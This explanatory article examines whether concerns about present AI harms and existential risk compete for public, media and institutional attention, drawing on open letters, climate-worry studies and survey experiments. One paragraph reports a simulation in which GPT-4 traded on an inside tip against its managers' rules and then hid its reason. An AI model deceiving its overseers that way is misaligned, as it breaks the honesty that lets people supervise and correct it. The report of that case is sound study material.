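# Whether concerns about different AI harms compete for attention or can be unified

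## Which harms of AI do campaigners argue over, and how did the dispute begin?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn public campaigns against many harms. Trade unions object to lost work, civil rights groups to discriminatory software, parents to chatbots that endanger children, and some computer scientists to future systems that people might fail to control. Since 2023 these campaigners have argued openly with one another. Some say that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the people whom AI already hurts. Others say that raising one concern helps the others, or at least does not hurt them.

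### The harms

The harms that campaigners argue over range from present harms to existential risk. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), lost work or damage to users' mental health. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Much of what people campaign about falls between the two.

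Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, pay or bargaining power because AI does work that people used to do. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) pointed to artists, whose work companies take for profit. A program trained on an illustrator's pictures can then make the kind of pictures her clients used to pay her for.

Malicious misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cite a model meant to generate medicines, which researchers showed in 2022 could instead generate new biochemical weapons.

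Autonomous system harm comes from an AI system acting in ways its developers or users did not authorise, and loss of control is the extreme case. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, traded shares in a simulation. It broke its managers' rules by trading on an inside tip, then concealed the reason for the trade. Häggström calls such instances isolated and relatively harmless, but he worries that a much more capable model might deceive people systematically.

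These cases all date from the dispute's early years, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Other campaigns have formed over discrimination in hiring, health care and policing; children's use of companion apps (chatbots that play the part of a friend); copyright; and data centres' electricity use.

### Who belongs to AI ethics and AI safety

Most of the argument comes from two overlapping communities of researchers and advocates. People in AI ethics work mainly on present harms: bias, privacy, misinformation, intellectual property, and energy use. People in AI safety work mainly on catastrophic and existential risk, especially what happens once AI can compete with humans for control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective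 altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. They trace the ethics side to critical theory and the social study of science. When a system goes wrong, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old inequity that the system repeats at scale.

The labels "ethics" and "safety" fit poorly. A biased policing tool is a matter of safety to the people the police stop. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" cannot belong to one side. They also object to "near term" and "long term", because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and trouble with controlling AI may arrive within a decade.

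Most safety papers aren't about catastrophe either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) surveyed 2,182 of them and found that only 28, or 1.3%, were about catastrophic risk. The most common subjects were attacks on models, bad outputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Some of the researchers may have been motivated by catastrophic risk without saying so, which this count would miss.

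AI safety and AI ethics also overlap in membership. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. That figure agrees with their separate rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) only if it leaves out every collaboration involving someone with keywords from both fields. Specialists do mostly collaborate within their own field, but 51% of authors with two or more papers have keywords from both.

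Open hostility is rare in research papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how they treat the other field, and checked by hand the few that seemed to engage with it. They found no real engagement in 95.4% of the papers. Only 32 papers rejected the other field outright, and ethics papers did so about four times as often as safety papers (1.48% versus 0.34%). The public quarrel took place in open letters, newspapers and social media posts.

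### From the Luddite award to the *Nature* editorial

In the mid-2010s, the best-known complaints about alarm over AI came from the technology's supporters. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave a mocking "Luddite award" to a loose group of AI sceptics that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, the journal *Nature* responded with an editorial defending the two men. Meanwhile, researchers who studied bias and surveillance were issuing their own warnings, and by 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, had published a proposal for bridging "near- and long-term" concerns.

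The division became a public fight in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter listed propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and loss of control of civilisation as dangers. Its first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

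Margaret Mitchell and her three co-authors on that paper objected within days. In a reply that DAIR published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they said that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations, and that the letter left out harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

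The charge of omission goes too far, because the Future of Life Institute's letter called for liability for harm caused by AI and raised propaganda and job losses. But it raised propaganda and job losses as questions about what people should allow to happen next, and the pause it proposed would have left every existing product on the market, as the institute's FAQs confirm. Those FAQs, published the same day as DAIR's reply, listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and environmental degradation as serious harms, and called present and future problems "not mutually exclusive".

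The argument widened in May 2023. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. The statement mentioned no present harm, but Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the release that the world had to both grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation and confront extinction.

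A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change plainly were urgent. It added that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they truly believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

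In late June *Nature*, which had once defended Musk and Hawking, took the critics' side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine feeds competition between nations to build it, which benefits technology firms, and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They also wanted governments to invite people who study AI's harms, and people from communities at risk of them, to consultations such as the coming British summit. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this request disapprovingly.

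### The distraction hypothesis and the replies to it

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Roytburg and Miller explain it most fully. Its proponents argue that talent, money and attention are finite, and that a focus on improbable but enormous dangers diverts them from harms that have already happened, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Justice for those communities then has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative danger. Bristow and colleagues record a version in which talk of extinction distracts regulators, academics and funders, so the claim is about institutions as much as newspaper readers.

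Campaigners who put present harms first disagree about whether the extinction risk is real. DAIR considers the danger a fantasy, so it sees any attention to it as wasted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but still puts present harms first because they are more urgent and researchers' resources are shrinking. Evidence that extinction is possible would greatly weaken DAIR's argument but barely affect the one from Brookings.

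The philosopher Huw Price gave the most developed answer to *Nature*. In *Nature and the Machines* (July 2023), Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Price dropped the word "absurd" from *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the version he published alone. There he granted that time and money are finite and that somebody must choose, and argued that this favours a joined-up approach.

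Price's main argument is that, in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a precaution works and costs *c*, and the disaster would cost *L*, the precaution is worth taking once the probability of disaster exceeds *c*/*L*, a threshold that falls as *L* grows. He offers commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude yardstick. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside therefore carries a much heavier burden of proof than anyone who wants to keep it in view, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it.

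An obvious objection is that, by this reasoning, a big enough imagined disaster would forbid almost anything. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This will not persuade the critics, who say that safety researchers assign such numbers without evidence. Even if the whole argument is accepted, it shows only that the risk deserves some attention. Price does not say how much, or whether that attention would be taken away from discrimination or labour.

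Others make the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention from catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues report the safety side's worry that solving only today's algorithmic harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Hinton has said that replacement by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias, though he added that people must confront bias urgently. Häggström looked for calls for ethics researchers to keep quiet and found few beyond a snide remark from Yudkowsky. His impression is that the demands for silence came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He places himself mostly in the safety camp, so his impression is weak evidence by itself, but the counts by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support it. However, ethics researchers also complain that safety advocates have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues", and that employers penalised some researchers for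 raising them.

By 2026 the camps' positions had changed. The Future of Life Institute was working with Florida's state agencies on dangerous companion apps, and broader coalitions had begun to form. On the ethics side, *Whose Safety?* renews the complaint with a different target. It warns that safety research is overtaking ethics at the main conferences, and that tests of AI may come to rely by default on a definition of harm that focuses on the model and omits who gets hurt. Few of the papers deal with catastrophe, so talk of extinction is unlikely to be the cause.

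### Three questions under one dispute

The dispute combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is whether attention is scarce. Häggström notes that a surge of interest in AI safety could take attention from a fixed supply or could increase attention to every concern about AI, and that only data can settle which. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no loss of concern about present harms among individuals, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that they did not examine funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

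Another question is whether the harms have common causes. Bristow and colleagues think that both communities care about the same causes, such as competitive pressure between companies and weak accountability. A single diagnosis might then cover both a biased hiring tool and a system that escapes its operators, but only if the causes are alike and not just described in similar words.

The remaining question is whether campaigners should act together. Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to become one discipline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They argue that the communities have different priorities and funders, that separate lines of inquiry have their own value, and that joint work on particular shared problems may be enough. Answers to the other questions don't decide this one. Even if attention is scarce, an alliance could be worthwhile if it reached supporters whom neither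 group could reach alone. Two harms could also have the same cause, yet the people fighting them might do better apart because each group could win votes that the other would lose.

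## Why might concern about one harm reduce concern about another?

The distraction hypothesis holds only if both concerns draw on something that people, news outlets or governments have in limited supply. A newspaper has only so many pages, for example, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. A concern may lose attention in one of these places and keep it in another. Other mechanisms have the opposite effect, so that alarm about one harm makes people more alert to the rest.

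### How concerns compete

Psychologists who think that worries compete within a person usually appeal to the "finite pool of worry," the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry reduces older ones. In 1991, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed the related idea that people have limited but renewable emotional resources for coping with events, and so generally prefer to spread events out over time. The psychologist Elke Weber later used the finite pool of worry to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

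Some early findings fit the idea that concern about one problem can reduce concern about another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites a study of Argentine farmers who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate. It also cites studies that linked the recession after 2008 to lower concern about climate change in Britain and the United States.

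How much concerns compete depends on what "finite" means. If a person's total worry is constant, more worry about extinction means an equal reduction in other worries, but these may be unrelated to AI, such as worry about a mortgage. If total worry only has an upper limit, a new worry displaces old ones only when the person is already close to that limit. Someone who rarely thinks about AI has plenty of room for more worry.

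In *The rise and fall of social problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. They described the news media and similar venues as "public arenas", each with a limited "carrying capacity". Problems, and the people who promote them, compete to enter an arena and then to stay there. Staying requires a steady supply of drama, which puts problems that don't change much at a disadvantage. A famous scientist's warning of extinction makes a more dramatic story than yet another report on a biased hiring tool, even if the tool has turned down thousands more applicants since the last report.

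Agenda-setting is the news media's influence over which issues the public considers important. Jian-Hua Zhu's 1992 zero-sum theory treats the public agenda as having a fixed size, so one issue can rise only when another falls. But the fixed size applies to the whole agenda, of which AI is a small part. A front-page story about extinction from AI might replace a story about facial recognition or one about interest rates. The distraction hypothesis is right only if such stories fairly often replace coverage of other AI harms, such as facial recognition.

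Concerns about different harms compete most obviously within institutions, which have limited time, money and staff. A committee that spends its spring on cyberattacks has less time for children's chatbots, and a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on both. Staff are harder to divert than money, at least in the short run. An expert on employment discrimination can't quickly become an expert on containing autonomous software, so a regulator that wants both kinds of expertise has to hire. The two concerns then compete once the hiring budget runs out.

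Harms that compete for news coverage can end up competing for laws too. *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) reviews evidence on how elected representatives react to shifts in media attention. A later version (2025) discusses the opportunity that well-funded lobby groups get to steer politics in their favor. People could therefore lose political protection from a harm that drops out of the news, even if the public cares about it as much as before.

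### How concerns reinforce one another

The main alternative to the finite pool hypothesis is affect generalisation, the hypothesis that fear of one threat makes people feel more vulnerable in general, and so worry more about other threats. Błaszczyk and Dyczek connect it to the sociologist Ulrich Beck's argument that experiencing one man-made danger makes people more aware of the others that modern societies produce. A parent who reads that a company couldn't stop its chatbot from giving a teenager dangerous advice may find it easier to believe that the company would struggle to control a more powerful AI system.

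Attention to AI as a whole can also grow. Suppose a newspaper appoints its first AI correspondent after a prominent warning about extinction. The correspondent has to file every week, and most weeks the news will be about layoffs, lawsuits and faulty products. Hilgartner and Bosk allowed for this kind of growth because they thought links between arenas produce feedback, as when coverage prompts a hearing, which then produces more coverage. Campaign groups may also grow together. Meyer and Imig, in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, recommend studying all the groups with a common agenda as one sector, since the political environment affects every group in it. If groups that work on different AI harms form such a sector, they may gain and lose members at the same time while still competing for the same donors.

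Distrust of AI companies may also link concerns about different harms. The same few companies build the models that people blame for lost work, deepfakes and dangerous experiments, so distrust that begins with one harm could carry over to another. There is some evidence that trust carries over in this way, though perceptions of risk may not change with it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that residents of Nanjing had more trust in their government's ability to control air pollution during the pandemic than before it, and attributed the increase to the government's handling of the virus. However, people with more trust didn't see the air as any less dangerous. By analogy, a scandal over a data centre might turn voters against an AI company without persuading them that its models could escape control.

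In economic terms, two concerns are substitutes, like tea and coffee, if more attention to one reduces attention to the other. They are complements, like printers and ink, if more attention to one increases attention to the other. One concern can both compete with and reinforce another, so the terms describe the net effect. That effect can also differ depending on which concern gets more attention. Warnings about extinction might make people more worried about their jobs, while news of layoffs might make extinction seem less pressing.

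Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that worries about different AI harms usually reinforce each other. He says that telling people about one danger of a technology seldom makes them less afraid of its other dangers, and more often increases that fear. He also thinks that measures against everyday harms and measures against extinction mostly help each other or have no effect on each other.

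Mowshowitz accepts that concern about one AI harm can sometimes reduce concern about another. Money from a fixed budget can't be spent on two risks at once, and some quick fixes for current systems won't work on stronger ones. In politics, opponents who hear five arguments often attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Remedies can also conflict. People who fear concentrated power may oppose the central control that others want as protection against runaway systems. In 2025 Mowshowitz complained that "ethics" concerns had made the word "safety" toxic to American officials, so that people worried about extinction struggled to get a hearing. If he is right, one concern harmed another by association rather than by competing for attention.

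His case is strongest for individuals. Somebody who has just learned that AI might help to make a weapon has no obvious reason to worry less about deepfakes. But his exceptions cover budgets and political argument, and much of the case for the distraction hypothesis rests on these. When he says "usually", he is judging how often those exceptions arise.

### Share and volume: an invented example

People can agree on how AI coverage changed and still disagree about whether one concern crowded out another. Suppose a newspaper's stories about AI harms each cover either present harms or existential risk, but not both. In one year it prints 100 stories, 80 on present harms and 20 on existential risk. The next year it prints 180, with 110 on present harms and 70 on existential risk.

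The share of stories about present harms fell from 80% to 61%, although the number of such stories rose by 30. A campaigner against discrimination could fairly complain that her subject no longer dominates, and a campaigner against extinction could fairly reply that nobody lost coverage.

Neither figure settles whether crowding out occurred. Crowding out is a fall that the rise of another concern *causes*, so the right comparison is with the coverage that present harms would have received if existential risk had stayed at 20 stories. Nobody can observe that number, and the answer changes with it:

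| Present-harm stories if existential risk had stayed at 20 | Present-harm stories printed | Effect of the extra existential-risk coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 110 | 30 gained |
| 110 | 110 | None |
| 130 | 110 | 20 lost |

The case in the last row is quite possible. If companies released many faulty products that year, editors might have wanted 130 stories about them but cut 20 to make room for stories about extinction. Coverage of present harms would then have grown that year even though extinction stories crowded some of it out.

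The example also shows why AI harms need not compete with one another even when the agenda is zero-sum. If the newspaper prints 10,000 stories each year, the 80 extra stories about AI replaced 80 stories about other subjects, and coverage of present harms still grew from 0.8% to 1.1% of its stories.

A harm's share of coverage matters most when an institution sets aside a fixed amount of time for AI. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings on AI a year and divides them in proportion to coverage. Present harms would get eight hearings in the first year and six in the second, despite the 30 extra stories about them.

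### What happened to climate concern during other crises

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test the finite pool of worry hypothesis, because it was a sudden, enormous new threat and many surveys already covered an older one, climate change.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Four questions were about how serious climate change was, and five were about whether it was real and caused by humans. The second set matters because, when other worries displaced concern about climate change in the recession after 2008, people expressed this as doubt that it was real.

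Answers hardly changed. There was no significant difference on three of the four questions about seriousness. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Four of the five answers about reality moved slightly towards *greater* belief in climate change. All of these shifts were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. When respondents had to choose the bigger threat to the UK's future, COVID-19 and climate change nearly tied, at 43% and 42%. For the world's future, climate change led by 55% to 33%.

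Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above* reports that Oleg Smirnov of Stony Brook University found 8 million tweets mentioning climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had gained users. Climate change lost both share and volume, unlike the present harms in the invented example.

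The panel is good evidence because it followed the same people, but it measured their beliefs about climate change more than their feelings about it. Someone can still rate climate change as very serious while lying awake over a sick relative. Evensen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring emotion more. They also suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry in the UK during the 2010s. If so, a newer concern might have held up less well.

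Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked about worry directly and tested it separately from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes the data: about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Most of the survey responses came from six cities in the United States, Italy and China between December 2019 and August 2020. As COVID-19 took up more attention, climate change and terrorism got less, but people didn't worry about them less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

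The poster goes further, claiming that "worry begets worry". The regressions in the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* support this only weakly. A tenfold rise in daily cases was associated with an increase in climate worry of a few hundredths of a point at most, and with no detectable change in worry about terrorism. It would be safer to say that worry held steady. Self-reported attention to climate change also changed little, so the clearest evidence for a finite pool of attention comes from the tweets and the news.

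The same supplement reports results for 5,059 Americans surveyed in April 2020. After adjustment for party and ideology, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, 0.17 points more about the economy, and almost no more about illegal immigration. If worry spreads, it seems to spread to some threats and not others. But a comparison between people can't establish that worry spreads, because some people worry about nearly everything. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 539 young British adults in which those who often worried about climate change also worried more often about politics, the economy and their relationships. An anxious temperament would produce this pattern even if each person's worries competed. The poster provides somewhat better evidence, because it found that people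 whose own worry about COVID-19 rose tended to become more worried about climate change too.

Other studies do find that concerns compete. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change and found that they expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. The drop remained after adjustment for climate news, natural disasters and political events. The effect was strongest in 2020 and had weakened by 2022, perhaps because people had recovered some capacity for worry or because the virus scared them less. Tweets are a poor guide to private worry, though, and the most frightened people may have been tweeting about the virus instead.

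Liu and colleagues found that people in Nanjing saw air pollution as less of a risk in 2022 than in 2018–2019. The air had become cleaner, but measured exposure didn't explain the drop. Residents were also more willing to accept pollution at any given concentration, which suggests that COVID-19 had changed their standard of comparison. Unlike Evensen's panel, the two surveys questioned different people, the first face to face and the second online, so some of the difference may come from the method.

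Liu and colleagues also cite the World Risk Poll, an international survey in which the share of people who named pollution as the greatest risk in their daily lives fell from 0.62% in 2019 to 0.38% in 2021. The share who named health rose from 14.67% to 19.57%. But the question allows only one answer, so anyone who switches to health has to abandon another answer, even if they worry about that other risk as much as ever.

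The most extreme test comes from Błaszczyk and Dyczek, who used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine from September and October 2023, some 19 months into the full-scale invasion. Respondents rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, and 52% chose 10, which meant their lives had changed completely. They also said how worried they were about suffering bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. If people have a finite pool of worry, those most affected by the war should have worried least about the weather.

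The people worst affected by the war worried more about climate change. Those who rated the war's effect at 10 had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low climate concern, compared with those who rated it at 5 or below, after adjustment for age, sex and region. An odds ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is. In the raw figures, 56% of the worst-affected group were highly concerned, against 44% of the least affected. Concern didn't rise steadily with the war's effect, since the figure for those who answered 6 to 9 was 40%.

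This finding fits poorly with the finite pool idea, but it doesn't prove that war makes people worry about the climate. The researchers surveyed each person only once, and people who give high ratings on one scale may tend to give them on others. The explanation could also be practical, since a family whose heating depends on a damaged power grid has good reason to fear a storm, even if its general outlook on risk hasn't changed.

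### What carries over to the harms of AI

In these studies, the new threat was immediate and the older one was slower or more distant. The distraction hypothesis concerns the reverse case, in which warnings about a distant threat reduce concern about present harms. Displacement is less likely there, because the finite pool of worry is mainly a theory of how urgent threats push out remote ones. If a pandemic barely reduced British concern about climate change, a warning about future machines is unlikely to stop a parent from worrying about a chatbot. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI messages support the same conclusion. The climate studies are more relevant to the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention away from catastrophe. They offer little evidence that people worry less about a distant danger during an emergency, but they do suggest that it can lose a lot of *attention*.

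Most people have had much less time to form opinions about AI than about climate change. If climate concern stayed steady because people had long been familiar with the issue, concern about AI may be easier to raise or lower.

AI harms are also more closely related to one another than COVID-19 is to climate change. In the data from Sisco and colleagues, COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and terrorism, but tweets and news about the economy and unemployment increased alongside those about COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was closing businesses. Some AI harms may be linked as closely as the pandemic and the economy were. For example, a story about a powerful new model can cover both jobs and cyberattacks. Bias and extinction have less in common, and journalists tend to call different experts about each.

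People can also have to choose between two harms when the harms are closely related. Liu and colleagues note that people make explicit trade-offs when two risks are part of the same decision, as when they accept nuclear power to limit climate change. AI involves similar trade-offs. For example, a company that monitors conversations to catch people making weapons reduces the privacy of all its users.

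The comparison with climate change is weakest for institutions. Governments mostly deal with pandemics and the climate through different ministries, experts and budgets. But a legislature may send every AI bill to the same committee, and a foundation may fund all its AI work from one programme. Time or money spent on one AI harm is then quite likely to be taken from another. The similarity between AI harms that should help worry spread from one to another could therefore also increase competition for time and money, which a survey of people's worries wouldn't detect.

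## How does the public respond to messages about different AI harms?

Studies of climate concern can only suggest by analogy how people might respond to warnings about AI, but several groups have tested AI messages directly. Some checked whether reading about one harm made people less concerned about another. Others tested which harm would get people to sign a petition or write to a politician.

### What headlines about extinction do to other concerns

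*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the main test of the distraction hypothesis in individuals. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

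Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Their "immediate risks" are much the same as present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

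Participants then rated the risks. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realised that this question might mix up two judgements, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

The table shows how reading about existential risk affected the ratings. A p-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. The adjusted p-values account for this.

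| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
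| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower ratings of immediate risks. Six of the seven estimated effects on those ratings are increases, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly more than chance.

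The awkward result is from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The drop was 0.42, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Study 3 didn't replicate it. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true effect there could be anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as Study 2's is therefore unlikely, at least for Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so we can't tell from it whether Britons reacted differently.

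The drop deserves some weight because it came from a clearer question than the significant increase did. It is also psychologically plausible, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may feel that a biased hiring tool matters less, without thinking biased tools are any less common. Residents of Nanjing seem to have changed their standard of comparison in a similar way when they accepted dirtier air after the pandemic. The article's abstract claims that existential risk narratives raise concern about catastrophe "without diminishing" other worries, but the data better support the weaker claim in the results section, that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

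### What the experiments leave open

The five headlines raised belief in existential risk only slightly, and on Study 3's ten-point scale the increase was not statistically significant after the adjustment. If people do have a finite pool of worry, such a small increase would displace very little concern about other harms, and these experiments could easily miss that displacement. Months of alarming news might have a larger effect than five headlines.

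King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which people who read expert commentary on AI's effects on society just once had noticeably different opinions days later, even when the commentary contradicted what they had believed. But the experiment was about the use of AI in government and did not compare different harms.

Rating scales also let people avoid choosing between harms, since a participant can give both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. This is odd if they took extinction literally, and it suggests that the scale doesn't measure differences in severity very well.

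Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes by impact, and gave them a petition for responsible AI development to support and sign. The article's main text gives no figures for either. The ranking would be closer to a legislator's decision, because moving one harm up means moving another down. But like the World Risk Poll's single-answer question, it can't show that anyone worries less.

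The petition matters because attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, and it found no correlation between the systems' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Some persuasion strategies barely changed support for a petition while others changed it by a quarter of a standard deviation, yet every strategy raised the rate of signing by 16 to 24 percentage points. Headlines about extinction could therefore change what people do about discrimination even if they don't change how concerned people say they are about it, and the reverse is also possible.

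The experiments count against the idea that mentioning extinction makes ordinary readers forget about present harms, but they didn't cover funders, regulators or newspapers.

Daniel Friedrich found similar results in a smaller study, a survey of students he ran in late 2023 as a four-week project for an AI governance course. Students he had prompted to think about AI safety reported more support for solving AI ethics problems, and those who were more concerned about one also tended to be more concerned about the other. He concluded that the two were "memetic allies" in public communication. The evidence is weak because students aren't typical of the public, and they can agree that a problem deserves solving without giving anything up.

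The correlation also appeared in a larger sample. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) put four statements to 1,800 people in the UK: that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives, that military AI could escalate conflicts, and that unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale, with a reliability of 0.81 out of 1. Hoes and Gilardi, however, found that existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups in their data. Both findings can be true, because people can tell the two kinds of risk apart even if those who worry more about one also tend to worry more about the other.

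Other recent work shows that longer arguments can change beliefs about extinction. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among those who had known little about the subject. These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The researchers didn't ask about discrimination or jobs, so the results don't show whether concern about those harms fell.

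### Polls that allow more than one worry

When polls let people express several concerns about AI, many express more than one. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, a 2026 British poll, 74% of respondents believed that AI would reduce the number of jobs, 59% were concerned about its effect on mental well-being and 57% worried about personal freedom. The first two figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents held both views.

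Two other surveys from 2026 show that the leading concern changes with the question. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 57% expected AI to lead to widespread unemployment, and that 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* covers a survey that June in which the university and its partners asked 2,055 UK adults about their own habits. It reports that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

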